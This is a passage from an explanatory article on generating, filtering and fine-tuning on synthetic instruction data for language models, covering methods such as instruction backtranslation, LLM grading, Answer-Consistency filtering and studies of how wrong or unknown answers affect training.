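All of the methods above use a model to write the answers. The web already contains many texts that would make good answers to the right question. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write the missing question. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers create training pairs by having a model translate a human-written sentence into another language, then using the translation as the source and the original sentence as the target.

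They started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers and about 502,000 passages from web pages. Each passage was the text under one heading. The method then has six steps:

1. Train LLaMA on the human-written pairs in reverse, with the answer $y$ as the input and the instruction $x$ as the output. This backward model estimates $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of an instruction given its answer.
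2. Use the backward model to write an instruction for every web passage. For a passage about pruning roses, it might write "How should I prune my roses in winter?"
3. Train a separate copy of LLaMA on the human-written pairs in the normal direction. Call this model $M_0$.
4. Have $M_0$ rate every new pair on a five-point scale, and keep the best.
5. Train LLaMA on the human-written pairs and the selected new ones to produce $M_1$.
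6. Have $M_1$ rate all the new pairs again, and train LLaMA on the updated selection to produce the final model, $M_2$.

The ratings matter because most web passages were not written as answers. They may refer to a missing photograph or advertise something. The second round kept the 41,821 pairs in the top category, about 8% of the total. Adding more of these pairs steadily improved LLaMA 7B, while adding unselected pairs did not improve it.

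The researchers also wanted the final model to distinguish a typical assistant's reply from a web page, so they added a fixed sentence to each kind of example. The human-written examples got an instruction to answer in the style of an AI assistant, and the web examples got an instruction to answer with knowledge from a web search.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the 65-billion-parameter version of the final model beat text-davinci-003 83.7% of the time. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human-written examples from the same source as the seeds, won 71.8%. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's responses, won 89.0% with only 33 billion parameters. On this test, human-written passages made better training data than a small set of human-written answers alone, but did not match distillation from ChatGPT.

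The method's weakness is that its judge and writer are both versions of LLaMA trained on the same 3,200 examples. The judge can detect a passage that does not fit its instruction, but it has no independent way to check whether the passage is true.

In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a model a web page. The model describes an imaginary person who might need help with something related to the page, and why, then writes that person's request. Given a page about soil acidity, it might describe a gardener whose blueberries are turning yellow, then write the gardener's question.

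To give the model examples, Zhu and colleagues first worked backward from 29,000 demanding requests by real users. For each request, they searched the web for a related page and had a model fill in a plausible user and motive. The whole approach, which they call *attributed grounding*, produced a dataset of 1 million instructions after filtering.

To measure the effect of the documents and situations, Zhu and colleagues generated 100,000 instructions with them and 100,000 from example requests alone. Llama 3 8B scored 15.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 58.3% on school mathematics after training on the first set, but at most 10.9 and 45.3% after training on the second, even though a much larger model had written the second set. Part of the difference in mathematics came from the choice of documents. When they kept the method but left out pages chosen for mathematics and code, the mathematics score fell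 to 50.3%, while the AlpacaEval score barely changed. They did not check the dataset for made-up facts.

### What a document leaves out

Documents supply facts that the generating model may not know, and a large collection of them makes every prompt different without anyone having to list topics. But they do not supply the current state of things a person might want to change. A calendar program's help page can explain how to cancel a meeting but does not show which meetings a particular user has. A saved page from an online shop may show an old price or an item that has since sold out.

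Attributed grounding, which ties a request to an imagined user, makes the request realistic without making it possible to carry out. A model can describe an accountant who needs to correct an error in the March spreadsheet, but no such spreadsheet exists unless someone creates it. A model has to inspect the real calendar, shop or file to know what can be done there.

### Which methods are still in use

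Most of these ideas are still in use, often several at a time. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's open-source tool for creating synthetic data, with which users have generated about 10 trillion tokens. To vary the data, the tool samples values such as topic, difficulty and persona from distributions the user specifies, rather than asking a model to be diverse. It then inserts these values into the prompt, sometimes with a passage from a document. Other models or programs check the results.

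Personas are still common, but NVIDIA now bases them on population statistics. For its American collection, a statistical model built from census tables chooses realistic combinations of characteristics such as age, education and location, and a language model then writes the description. When NVIDIA used only a language model, the personas didn't match even the age distribution of the population. The Allen Institute for AI used this collection to generate about 220,000 instruction examples for each training mixture of its Olmo 3 Think models.

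Backtranslation also works for material other than web pages. The security company CrowdStrike had many database queries written by its analysts but lacked matching requests in ordinary language. It used NVIDIA's tool to generate those requests and trained a model on the pairs. The model's queries were syntactically valid 96% of the time but averaged only 2.5 out of 5 for doing what the user asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly lower on both measures.

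NVIDIA now also uses rephrasing to make its Nemotron models less sensitive to how instructions are worded. The accuracy of early versions varied by up to 15 percentage points when the same questions came with differently worded instructions. Training on many generated wordings roughly halved the variation.

Greco and colleagues caution that synthetic data is weaker when its subject changes quickly or when programs cannot easily check the result. Both are common in tasks that involve acting on a computer. Zhao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NexForge*, address such tasks, and they still use Self-Instruct for part of the work. Their system invents work situations in four ways:

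- It prompts a model with situations that it has already accepted, much as Self-Instruct does.
- It gives a model random keywords from the field.
- It searches the web for those keywords to find real situations.
- It divides a broad area of work into narrower ones.

The system then chooses the type of task separately, using proportions based on research into what people do in that line of work. Without this step, a set of 2,000 command-line tasks contained only about three types, compared with 24 in the full set of 3,600. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier methods such as Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and GLAN mainly produce text. Their system also has to find or create the files and install the software before a model can attempt a task.

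## Filtering the generated data

Every one of these methods produces some faulty examples, so nearly all of them include a filter. Most filters compute a score $s(x, y)$ for an instruction $x$ and its answer $y$, and keep the examples that reach a threshold $\tau$:

$$S = \{(x, y) : s(x, y) \ge \tau\}.$$

Filters differ mainly in how they score examples, which also determines the faults they miss. The filters below judge only text, unlike those that run code or act in an environment.

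### Rules and near-duplicates

Simple rules take little compute, and researchers still use them. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) generated new instructions with Llama 3.1 8B and filtered them with the unchanged Self-Instruct rules, including the ROUGE-L limit of 0.7 and the ban on words such as "image".

To catch instructions that ask for the same thing in different words, which ROUGE-L misses, a program can compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

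$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. "Summarise this article" and "Give the main points of the text" would probably have a high cosine, so a filter could drop one of them.

Embeddings can also measure the variety of a whole set. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tests one method that picks a set of examples with a high Vendi score, which is roughly the number of truly different items it contains. Two unrelated examples count as 2, two identical ones as 1, and two with a cosine similarity of 0.9 as about 1.2.

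A filter that removes instructions with similar meanings can discard useful examples, though. "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?" are nearly the same request, but the answers are no and yes, and a model may learn more from seeing both. Embeddings of instructions also don't represent the answers, so a varied set can still contain many errors.

### Grading by a language model

Another model can check the answers by grading them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT score the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA on them exactly as Taori and colleagues had trained Alpaca. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts. They preferred the new model on 63 and Alpaca on 33, with 64 ties.

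A model trained on 9,229 randomly chosen Alpaca examples did worse than the one trained on the selected examples, so the gain came from the selection and not just from using fewer examples. The threshold also mattered. A threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on them beat Alpaca on only two of four test sets.

Filtering also hurt performance on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 after training on the filtered set and 40.9 after training on the full set. The filter also removed a larger share of programming examples than of other examples. It kept 85 of 718, whereas it would have kept about 127 at the overall rate. Chen and colleagues attribute the model's weak coding to this.

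A grader can only reject errors it recognizes. Chen and colleagues warn that stronger models write fluent wrong answers that are harder to detect. The problem is probably worst when a model grades its own work, as in instruction backtranslation. A strict threshold helps somewhat. Li and colleagues got better results by keeping only the top category than by keeping all 195,043 pairs with a self-assigned grade of 4 or more.

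### Judging a request by its worst response

A *reward model* is trained on people's preferences between responses and gives each response a single score for quality. Yu and colleagues' method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences, uses these scores to judge the request itself. If a request is vague or garbled, the model answering it has to guess what it means, so at least one of many responses will probably be poor.

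The researchers were preparing data for preference training, in which a model learns to make the better of two responses more likely than the worse one. They took 20,000 real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had Llama 3.1 8B answer each one 64 times. For each request they then recorded three things:

- the reward of the worst response, $\min_i r(x, y_i)$
- the length of that response
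- the gap in reward between the best and worst responses

The filter kept a request if its worst response was better and longer than the median worst response, and if the gap in quality between its best and worst responses was smaller than the median gap. This left 4,538 requests. GPT-4 had rated about 32% of the original requests as low quality, and the filter removed all of those.

They also generated requests with Self-Instruct, showing the model eight WildChat requests at a time. The following table gives the results of training on each set. A language model judges the responses in all three tests.

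| Requests | Filtered afterward | Number | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | no | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Human | yes | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Generated from unfiltered examples | no | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Generated from unfiltered examples | yes | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Generated from filtered examples | no | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
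| Generated from filtered examples | yes | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Filtering the human requests improved results on every test. When both sets were filtered, the generated requests scored higher than the human ones on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on the other two tests, so Yu and colleagues' conclusion that generated requests outperform human ones depends on which sets are compared. Filtering twice wasn't clearly better than filtering once. When the examples in the prompt were already good, filtering the output raised one score and lowered two.

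The same thresholds removed 77% of the human requests but only 19% of the requests that models generated from unfiltered examples. Models rarely write garbled requests, so this kind of filter has less to remove from synthetic data.

Some good requests also have a large gap between the best and worst responses. Yu and colleagues found that the requests removed for this reason included coding and other technical requests, not all of which were bad. Such tasks often need precise details, so one attempt may succeed where another fails completely. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models' scores as coarse and biased by surface features such as length.

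Kim and colleagues also argue that how useful a request is depends on the model being trained. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a request, its responses don't differ in quality, so it can't learn from comparing them. This conflicts somewhat with the preference for small gaps, although a request with a below-median gap can still produce responses of different quality. A dataset filtered only once can also become too easy as the model improves. In their method, a larger model compares two responses during training and adds a requirement to the request if it rates them equally good. A small model trained this way averaged 52.0 on instruction-following tests, compared with 50.5 when trained on fixed requests.

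### Agreement among sampled answers

Some questions have a short answer that a program can compare, such as a number. For these, a model can answer the same question $K$ times, and a program can count the votes $V(a)$ for each answer $a$. *Self-Consistency filtering* keeps the question if the most common answer has a large enough share of the votes,

$$\max_a \frac{V(a)}{K} \ge \tau,$$

and usually treats that answer as correct. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), raising $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.7 on mathematics problems widened the difference in accuracy between the preferred and rejected responses from 18% to 68%. *Semantic Voting* (2025) extends the idea to translations and summaries by grouping responses with similar meanings.

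*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) adds a second check, which relies on a different way of generating questions. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Each prompt contains two seed questions, and the model first reasons about their subject, their difficulty and what makes them good, instead of just continuing the list. It then writes a new question of similar difficulty with a single short answer, and solves it step by step.

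Solving a question while writing it can be easier than solving it afterward. A model can start from $x = 7$ and build an equation around it, whereas anyone who sees only the finished equation has to find the 7. The *Answer-Consistency* filter uses this difference. The model answers the finished question $K$ more times without seeing its earlier work, and the filter keeps the question only if the stated answer $a_0$ matches the majority:

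$$a_0 = \arg\max_a V(a).$$

Suppose the new question is "A car drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?" If the town is 120 km away, the car covers 240 km in five hours, so the answer is 48 km/h. The tempting mistake is to average the two speeds, which gives 50 km/h. The table shows how the filter handles eight newly generated answers, first from a model that usually avoids this mistake and then from one that usually makes it.

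| Fresh answers | Stated answer | Decision | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 six times, 50 twice | 48 | keep | gains a correct example |
| 48 six times, 50 twice | 50 | discard | avoids a wrong answer |
| 48 twice, 50 six times | 50 | keep | gains a wrong answer |
| 48 twice, 50 six times | 48 | discard | loses a correct example |

Self-Consistency with a threshold of 50% would keep the question in all four cases, treating 48 as correct in the first two and 50 in the last two. Answer-Consistency is stricter, but both filters fail when the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts.

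Taking more samples does not help majority voting when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Suppose each attempt is right with probability 0.7 and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. The right answer then gets at least five of eight votes about 81% of the time. If the probability is 0.3, it does so only about 6% of the time. With more samples, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

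Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often majority voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, using 64 answers per question from each of two small models. Compared with a single answer, majority voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose by three or four percentage points because a few questions gained a lot. Strong agreement was a poor sign of correctness, since in the group of questions with the most agreement, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

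These figures are probably close to a worst case for filtering. The questions were very hard for both models, and wrong answers coincide more easily on a multiple-choice test than when the answer can be any number. A model's own questions will often be easier for it. But the results are a reason not to trust agreement when a model writes questions at the edge of its ability, which are often the ones developers want most.

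Agreement also cannot establish facts that are missing from the text, such as whether the 3 pm meeting mentioned in a request is on the user's calendar.

### How much reasoning and filtering help

Yu and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and science with 893 seed questions from s1k, a set of hard questions collected for training. Qwen3-4B wrote the new questions and answers, and the researchers used them to train Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning. The base model makes 16 attempts at each question, a program compares the final answers with the stored one, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. If the stored answer is wrong, training reinforces attempts that reach the same wrong answer.

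The table gives the average accuracy on GPQA Diamond and three mathematics tests, MATH500, AIME 2024 and AMC 23.

| Training data | Questions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.1 |
| The s1k seed questions | 893 | 44.6 |
| OpenMathReasoning, an existing public set | 10,000 | 47.5 |
| Self-Instruct, no reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| Self-Instruct, reasoning for answers only | 5,000 | 49.5 |
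| The same, Self-Consistency | 3,467 | 53.6 |
| The same, Rejecting Instruction Preferences | 2,254 | 54.5 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| The same, Self-Consistency | 4,034 | 55.1 |
| The same, Rejecting Instruction Preferences | 2,419 | 56.2 |
| The same, Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 57.2 |
| The same, Answer-Consistency, larger set | 10,000 | 58.7 |

The increase from 42.7 to 53.0 combines two changes, because the first model used no reasoning for either its questions or its answers. Adding reasoning for the answers alone accounts for 6.8 of the 10.3 points, and adding reasoning before writing the question accounts for the other 3.5.

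Every filter improved the results even though it left less data. To separate quality from quantity, Yu and colleagues also trained on 893 questions from each source. Models trained on the seed questions scored 44.6, compared with 49.1 for Self-Instruct with reasoned answers and 50.9 for CoT-Self-Instruct. Filtering the CoT-Self-Instruct data with Answer-Consistency raised the score to 54.2, and the other two filters gave 52.7 and 53.1. AIME and AMC are short competition exams, so differences of about a point between filters are weak evidence. The gain from filtering is larger and more consistent.

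Writing the answer together with the question seems to help mainly by making the filter possible. Without filtering, the data scored 53.4 when the model reasoned about the question but answered it separately, about the same as the 53.0 it scored when the model wrote both together. The filter also depends on the model reasoning through its answers. Only 646 of 5,000 questions passed Answer-Consistency when the model answered without reasoning, compared with 2,926 when it reasoned.

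The paper describes this as self-training, but the main experiment is closer to distillation, because the base model learns from answers written by Qwen3-4B, a further-trained version of it. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote the answers itself. The unfiltered scores were 42.5 for questions written with reasoning and about 42 for Self-Instruct questions, so the advantage of using reasoning to write questions almost disappeared. Filtering with Self-Consistency raised the 42.5 to 44.6. Much of the gain in the table therefore came from having a better model write the answers.

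For open-ended requests, the model lists what two seed requests have in common, makes a plan, and writes one new request. These requests have no stated answer to check, so Yu and colleagues use a simpler form of Rejecting Instruction Preferences that scores a request only by the lowest reward among its responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 preference pairs from each source and averaged its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, using two GPT-4 models as judges for each benchmark.

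| Source of requests | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat users | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, short reasoning | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, full plan | 53.9 | 54.7 |

The model scored 27.1 before this training. Among the synthetic sources, the full plan made the biggest difference, and filtering added less than a point to it. The last column gives the fairest comparison with human requests, because the seeds for the synthetic requests came from a version of WildChat that this kind of filter had already cleaned. The synthetic requests still lead there by 4 points. They also led when the model generated new responses throughout training. It scored 67.1 with filtered synthetic requests and 63.1 with unfiltered human ones.

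### How filtering narrows the data

Yu and colleagues noticed that applying a single threshold to the worst response's reward score changed the mix of topics, because scores are distributed differently in each category. Suppose the worst responses to story requests typically score between 0.5 and 0.8, while the worst responses to programming requests score between 0.2 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would then remove nearly all the programming requests and keep the story requests, even if both were equally clear.

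They avoided this by comparing each request only with others written from the same pair of seeds. The model wrote 32 new requests for each of 5,000 pairs, both seeds in a pair coming from the same category, and the filter kept the highest-scoring request for each pair. This fixes the number of requests per category in advance, but it requires generating 160,000 requests to keep 5,000. It does not prevent narrowing within a category, where the safest kind of request may still score highest.

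Agreement filters narrow the data differently, by discarding questions the model cannot answer consistently. Some of these questions are badly written, but others are just hard. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) describes choosing the threshold for programming problems as a trade-off between variety and noise.

Filtering for variety alone is not a solution either. Yu, Yuan and colleagues tried a filter that labels the topics and intentions in each request and drops requests that add no new label. It kept 9,952 of the 20,000 WildChat requests. The trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 48.4 to 40.1, though its scores on the other two tests rose slightly.

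### Selecting for coverage of a target

If developers know what they want a model to do, they can select examples that cover that target. Ba and colleagues represent each instruction as an embedding $\phi$. A matrix $A$ records which directions the training data already covers, and a matrix $Q$ records which directions are common in a sample of real target questions. The value of adding an instruction is

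$$a = \frac{\phi^\top A^{-1} Q A^{-1} \phi}{1 + \phi^\top A^{-1} \phi}.$$

With only one direction, these are all plain numbers, and the formula becomes $Q\phi^2 / \big(A(A + \phi^2)\big)$. If $Q = 1$ and $\phi = 1$, an example is worth 0.5 when the data has little of its kind ($A = 1$), but only about 0.009 when $A = 10$. An instruction is therefore valuable if it resembles the target questions and the data doesn't already have many like it.

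This value does not depend on the answer, so Ba and colleagues add a second score. They estimate how one training step on an example, including its answer, would change the model's error on 512 real questions with trusted answers. The method adds examples one at a time. At step $s$, it takes the $2s$ candidates with the best predicted effect and adds the unused one that contributes the most coverage.

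The test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on 2,048 real examples. The method selected from 4,096 synthetic solutions, 65% of which a checker had confirmed as correct. With 128 selected examples, the model answered 87.34% of 1,024 held-out questions correctly, compared with 86.07% for the next-best method, which ranks examples by predicted effect alone, and 85.19% for selection by coverage alone. The lead over the next-best method was about 13 questions. With 512 examples that lead disappeared, but the lead over coverage alone grew to 2.99 points, which is better evidence that a selection method needs to consider the answers.

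In a separate test with real texts and artificial labels, Ba and colleagues planted errors of known size. Coverage ranked a helpful example above a harmful one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A formula that also used the planted errors did so 99% of the time.

The method needs trusted answers because in practice nobody knows the errors in advance. Ba and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that one cannot tell from synthetic answers alone whether they are right or consistently wrong about something the real data does not cover. For example, if every synthetic solution averages the two speeds, the data looks the same as it would if averaging were correct. Telling the difference requires at least some real examples of that kind, with trusted answers.

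## Fine-tuning on the data and the effect of wrong answers

Filtering removes only some of the wrong answers in a generated dataset. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on data in which nearly half of the examples had some fault, and the tuned model still followed instructions far better than before.

### What the loss measures

Fine-tuning lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$ given earlier, which sums $-\log p$ over the tokens of the answer. Some setups also include the request's tokens, multiplied by a prompt loss weight, which Wang and colleagues set to 0. The model therefore learns to reproduce any wrong answers in the data, while a badly worded instruction affects training only as context for its answer.

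The loss does not depend on whether the answer is true. In the earlier question about a car's average speed, the right answer is 48 km/h and the tempting wrong one is 50. Suppose the model gives "48" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3. If the stored answer is 50, the loss on that token is $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$, and training reduces it by making "50" more likely, just as it would make "48" more likely if the stored answer were 48.

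The wrong answer even has the larger effect. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible token a score $z$, and for the stored token

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

This is $-0.7$ for "50" and $-0.3$ for "48". Training on an answer the model rarely gives therefore changes the scores more than training on one it usually gives.

Wrong answers do less damage when they are in the minority. If a dataset repeated the speed question many times, with 48 as the answer in 60% of cases and 50 in the rest, the loss would be lowest when the model gave those answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A program that always picks the most probable token would still output 48. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over ten numbers, each would get a probability of 0.04. Real datasets rarely repeat a question, so this applies only to the extent that the model treats similar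 questions alike. But it suggests that scattered errors are less harmful than one mistake that recurs throughout the data.

### Training without a stored answer

Preference training and reinforcement learning can use a generated instruction without a generated answer, because they learn from the model's own responses. A common version of reinforcement learning, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same instruction, gives each a numerical reward $r_i$ and compares it with the others:

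$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts at the speed question give the correct answer, 48, and six give 50. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $A_i$ is 1.73 for the two correct attempts and $-0.58$ for the others. If the program that assigns the reward wrongly stores 50 as the answer, the signs flip, and training makes the two correct attempts less likely.

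So these methods need a trustworthy reward rather than a trustworthy answer. For mathematics, the reward often comes from a stored answer, and filters such as Answer-Consistency remove some wrong answers. For open-ended requests, the reward comes from a reward model or a judge. For tasks in an environment, it comes from a verifier, which can also be wrong.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested both kinds of training on a 1-billion-parameter base model. They took correct worked solutions from GSM8K and used a program to insert six kinds of mistakes that the model had made, such as multiplying instead of dividing. A third of the corrupted versions had mistakes in both the steps and the final answer, a third only in the steps, and a third only in the final answer. They fine-tuned the model on each version and then trained it further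 with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. A question counts as solved if at least one of two attempts is right.

| Data for supervised fine-tuning | Solved after fine-tuning (%) | Solved after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.00 |
| Correct solutions | 43.61 | 60.71 |
| Solutions with mistakes in every example, average | 13.80 | about 60 |
| Eight three-line sums, correct | | 60.93 |
| Eight three-line sums, wrong | | 69.30 |

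During supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the mistakes in its training data. In the worst version, accuracy fell by 43.57 points, to almost zero. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, no version scored more than 1.83 points below the one first fine-tuned on correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that the supervised stage mainly teaches the layout of a solution and that reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that works.

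The recovery depended on correct rewards, since the researchers corrupted only the first-stage data. The experiment also covered just one small model and one kind of problem. The finding that eight wrong sums beat correct solutions is less convincing than the recovery, because eight correct sums in the same format did 8 points worse for no obvious reason.

### The audit of the Self-Instruct data

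Wang and colleagues measured how many errors their dataset contained. They randomly sampled 200 instructions, with one instance of each, and one of the researchers judged every part.

| Part of the example | Judged valid |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 92% |
| Input, given the instruction | 79% |
| Output, given both | 58% |
| All three together | 54% |

If the sample is typical, about 35,000 of the 82,439 outputs were unacceptable. With 200 examples, the 58% acceptance rate could be off by about 7 points either way, and with a single judge, agreement between judges can't be measured. GPT-3 was better at answering than the 58% suggests, because some of the requests were themselves faulty. At most 79% of the examples had both a valid instruction and a suitable input, and 54% had an acceptable output as well, so GPT-3 answered at least 54/79, or about two-thirds, of the sound requests acceptably.

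Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by noting that most of the faulty examples were still partly correct or in the right format. The loss is summed over tokens, so the model still learns a good deal from a partly correct output. In the earlier "hello" example, the output was "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2". If GPT-3 had written 3 vowels, every other token would still have been right, including the marker that ends the answer. Plain GPT-3's most obvious failing was that it did not stop, and an example with the wrong vowel count corrects that as well as a correct one.

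The errors still hurt performance, since GPT-3 did 10% better when it was tuned on outputs that text-davinci-003 had rewritten. But that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. The new outputs may also have been clearer or more detailed, and the unsuitable inputs remained. Training a model on data with only the wrong outputs corrected would have separated these effects, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

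### Does tuning teach more than format?

One explanation for these results is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with people. The hypothesis comes from LIMA, a 2023 project that fine-tuned a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, 750 from web forums and 250 written by hand. If the hypothesis is right, a wrong answer in a good format should be nearly as useful for fine-tuning as a right one.

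Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found support for this in *Long Is More for Alignment* by training Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, without checking whether those answers were correct. GPT-4 preferred this model in 46.3% of comparisons with a model trained on LIMA's data, and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%. The long-answer model also beat one trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had graded highest. Most of the long answers had a grade of 3.5, below the 4.5 that Chen and colleagues required for AlpaGasus.

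GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, but this probably doesn't explain the win over LIMA, since the two models wrote answers of similar length. People also preferred the new model to one trained on all of Alpaca, in 71.0% of 425 judgments, although the researchers had told them to ignore length. The new model did about as well as the others or better on tests of reasoning and factual knowledge. But an answer graded 3.5 isn't necessarily false, so the study is better evidence that detailed answers help than that wrong ones are harmless.

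*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) looked more directly at what a student model learns from its teacher. They trained LLaMA models on a large collection of public conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The student closely matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for untuned LLaMA and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT.

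However, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA became less accurate on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. It scored 20 before training and 15 afterward, while ChatGPT scored 31. Crowd workers had evidently missed many of the errors in confident, well-organized answers. When the researchers trained LLaMA instead on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the test, its score rose to 27. Few of the test's answers could have been among the 6,000, so most of this gain probably came from better recall of facts that LLaMA had already seen.

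Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) provide the main evidence on the other side in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples and sorted the remaining errors by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ depends on the model and the task.

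They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and one on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test questions and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same questions, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. This weakens the evidence for the hypothesis that comes from preference judgments, including much of the study of long answers.

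Better scores after more training do not prove that a model has gained a new ability, since some abilities may just take more examples to bring out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that level:

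$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program might contain a prompt, a small change to the weights, or compressed training examples. Nobody can compute the minimum program length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. In experiments on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. With a model that had only been pretrained, the best performance usually required programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After the model's developers trained it further, far shorter programs reached the same level.

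On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible, and later training makes it easy to reach. This fits both the rapid gains in format and the slower gains in mathematics. It also allows for fine-tuning that adds new behavior. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would not have produced on its own, and that reinforcement learning sometimes only strengthens behavior the model already had.

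### True answers that the student does not know

A correct answer can also do harm if it states a fact the student never learned in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this with Google's PaLM 2-S and simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked the base model each question with ten prompts, and for each prompt they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, highly known if the most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and maybe known if the most probable answer was right with only some of them.

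They then fine-tuned copies of the model on facts from a single category and tested them on other questions. The table compares stopping at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with continuing for 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions, best point (%) | All test questions, 50 passes (%) | Highly known questions, 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
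| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong, although all of its training answers were true. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to state things without a basis, and that this habit spreads to other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another study's related finding that newly learned answers became more probable even in contexts where they were irrelevant.

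The damage came late in training because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed datasets, a simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If the training set had equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy would be about 40.6% once the model had learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it had learned them all. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

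The risk is greater in distillation than in the original Self-Instruct, because a stronger teacher can supply facts that the student does not know. Wang and colleagues trained for two passes over the data, and Gudibande and colleagues for one. This may have limited the harm, though models differ in how many passes they need to learn a fact.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

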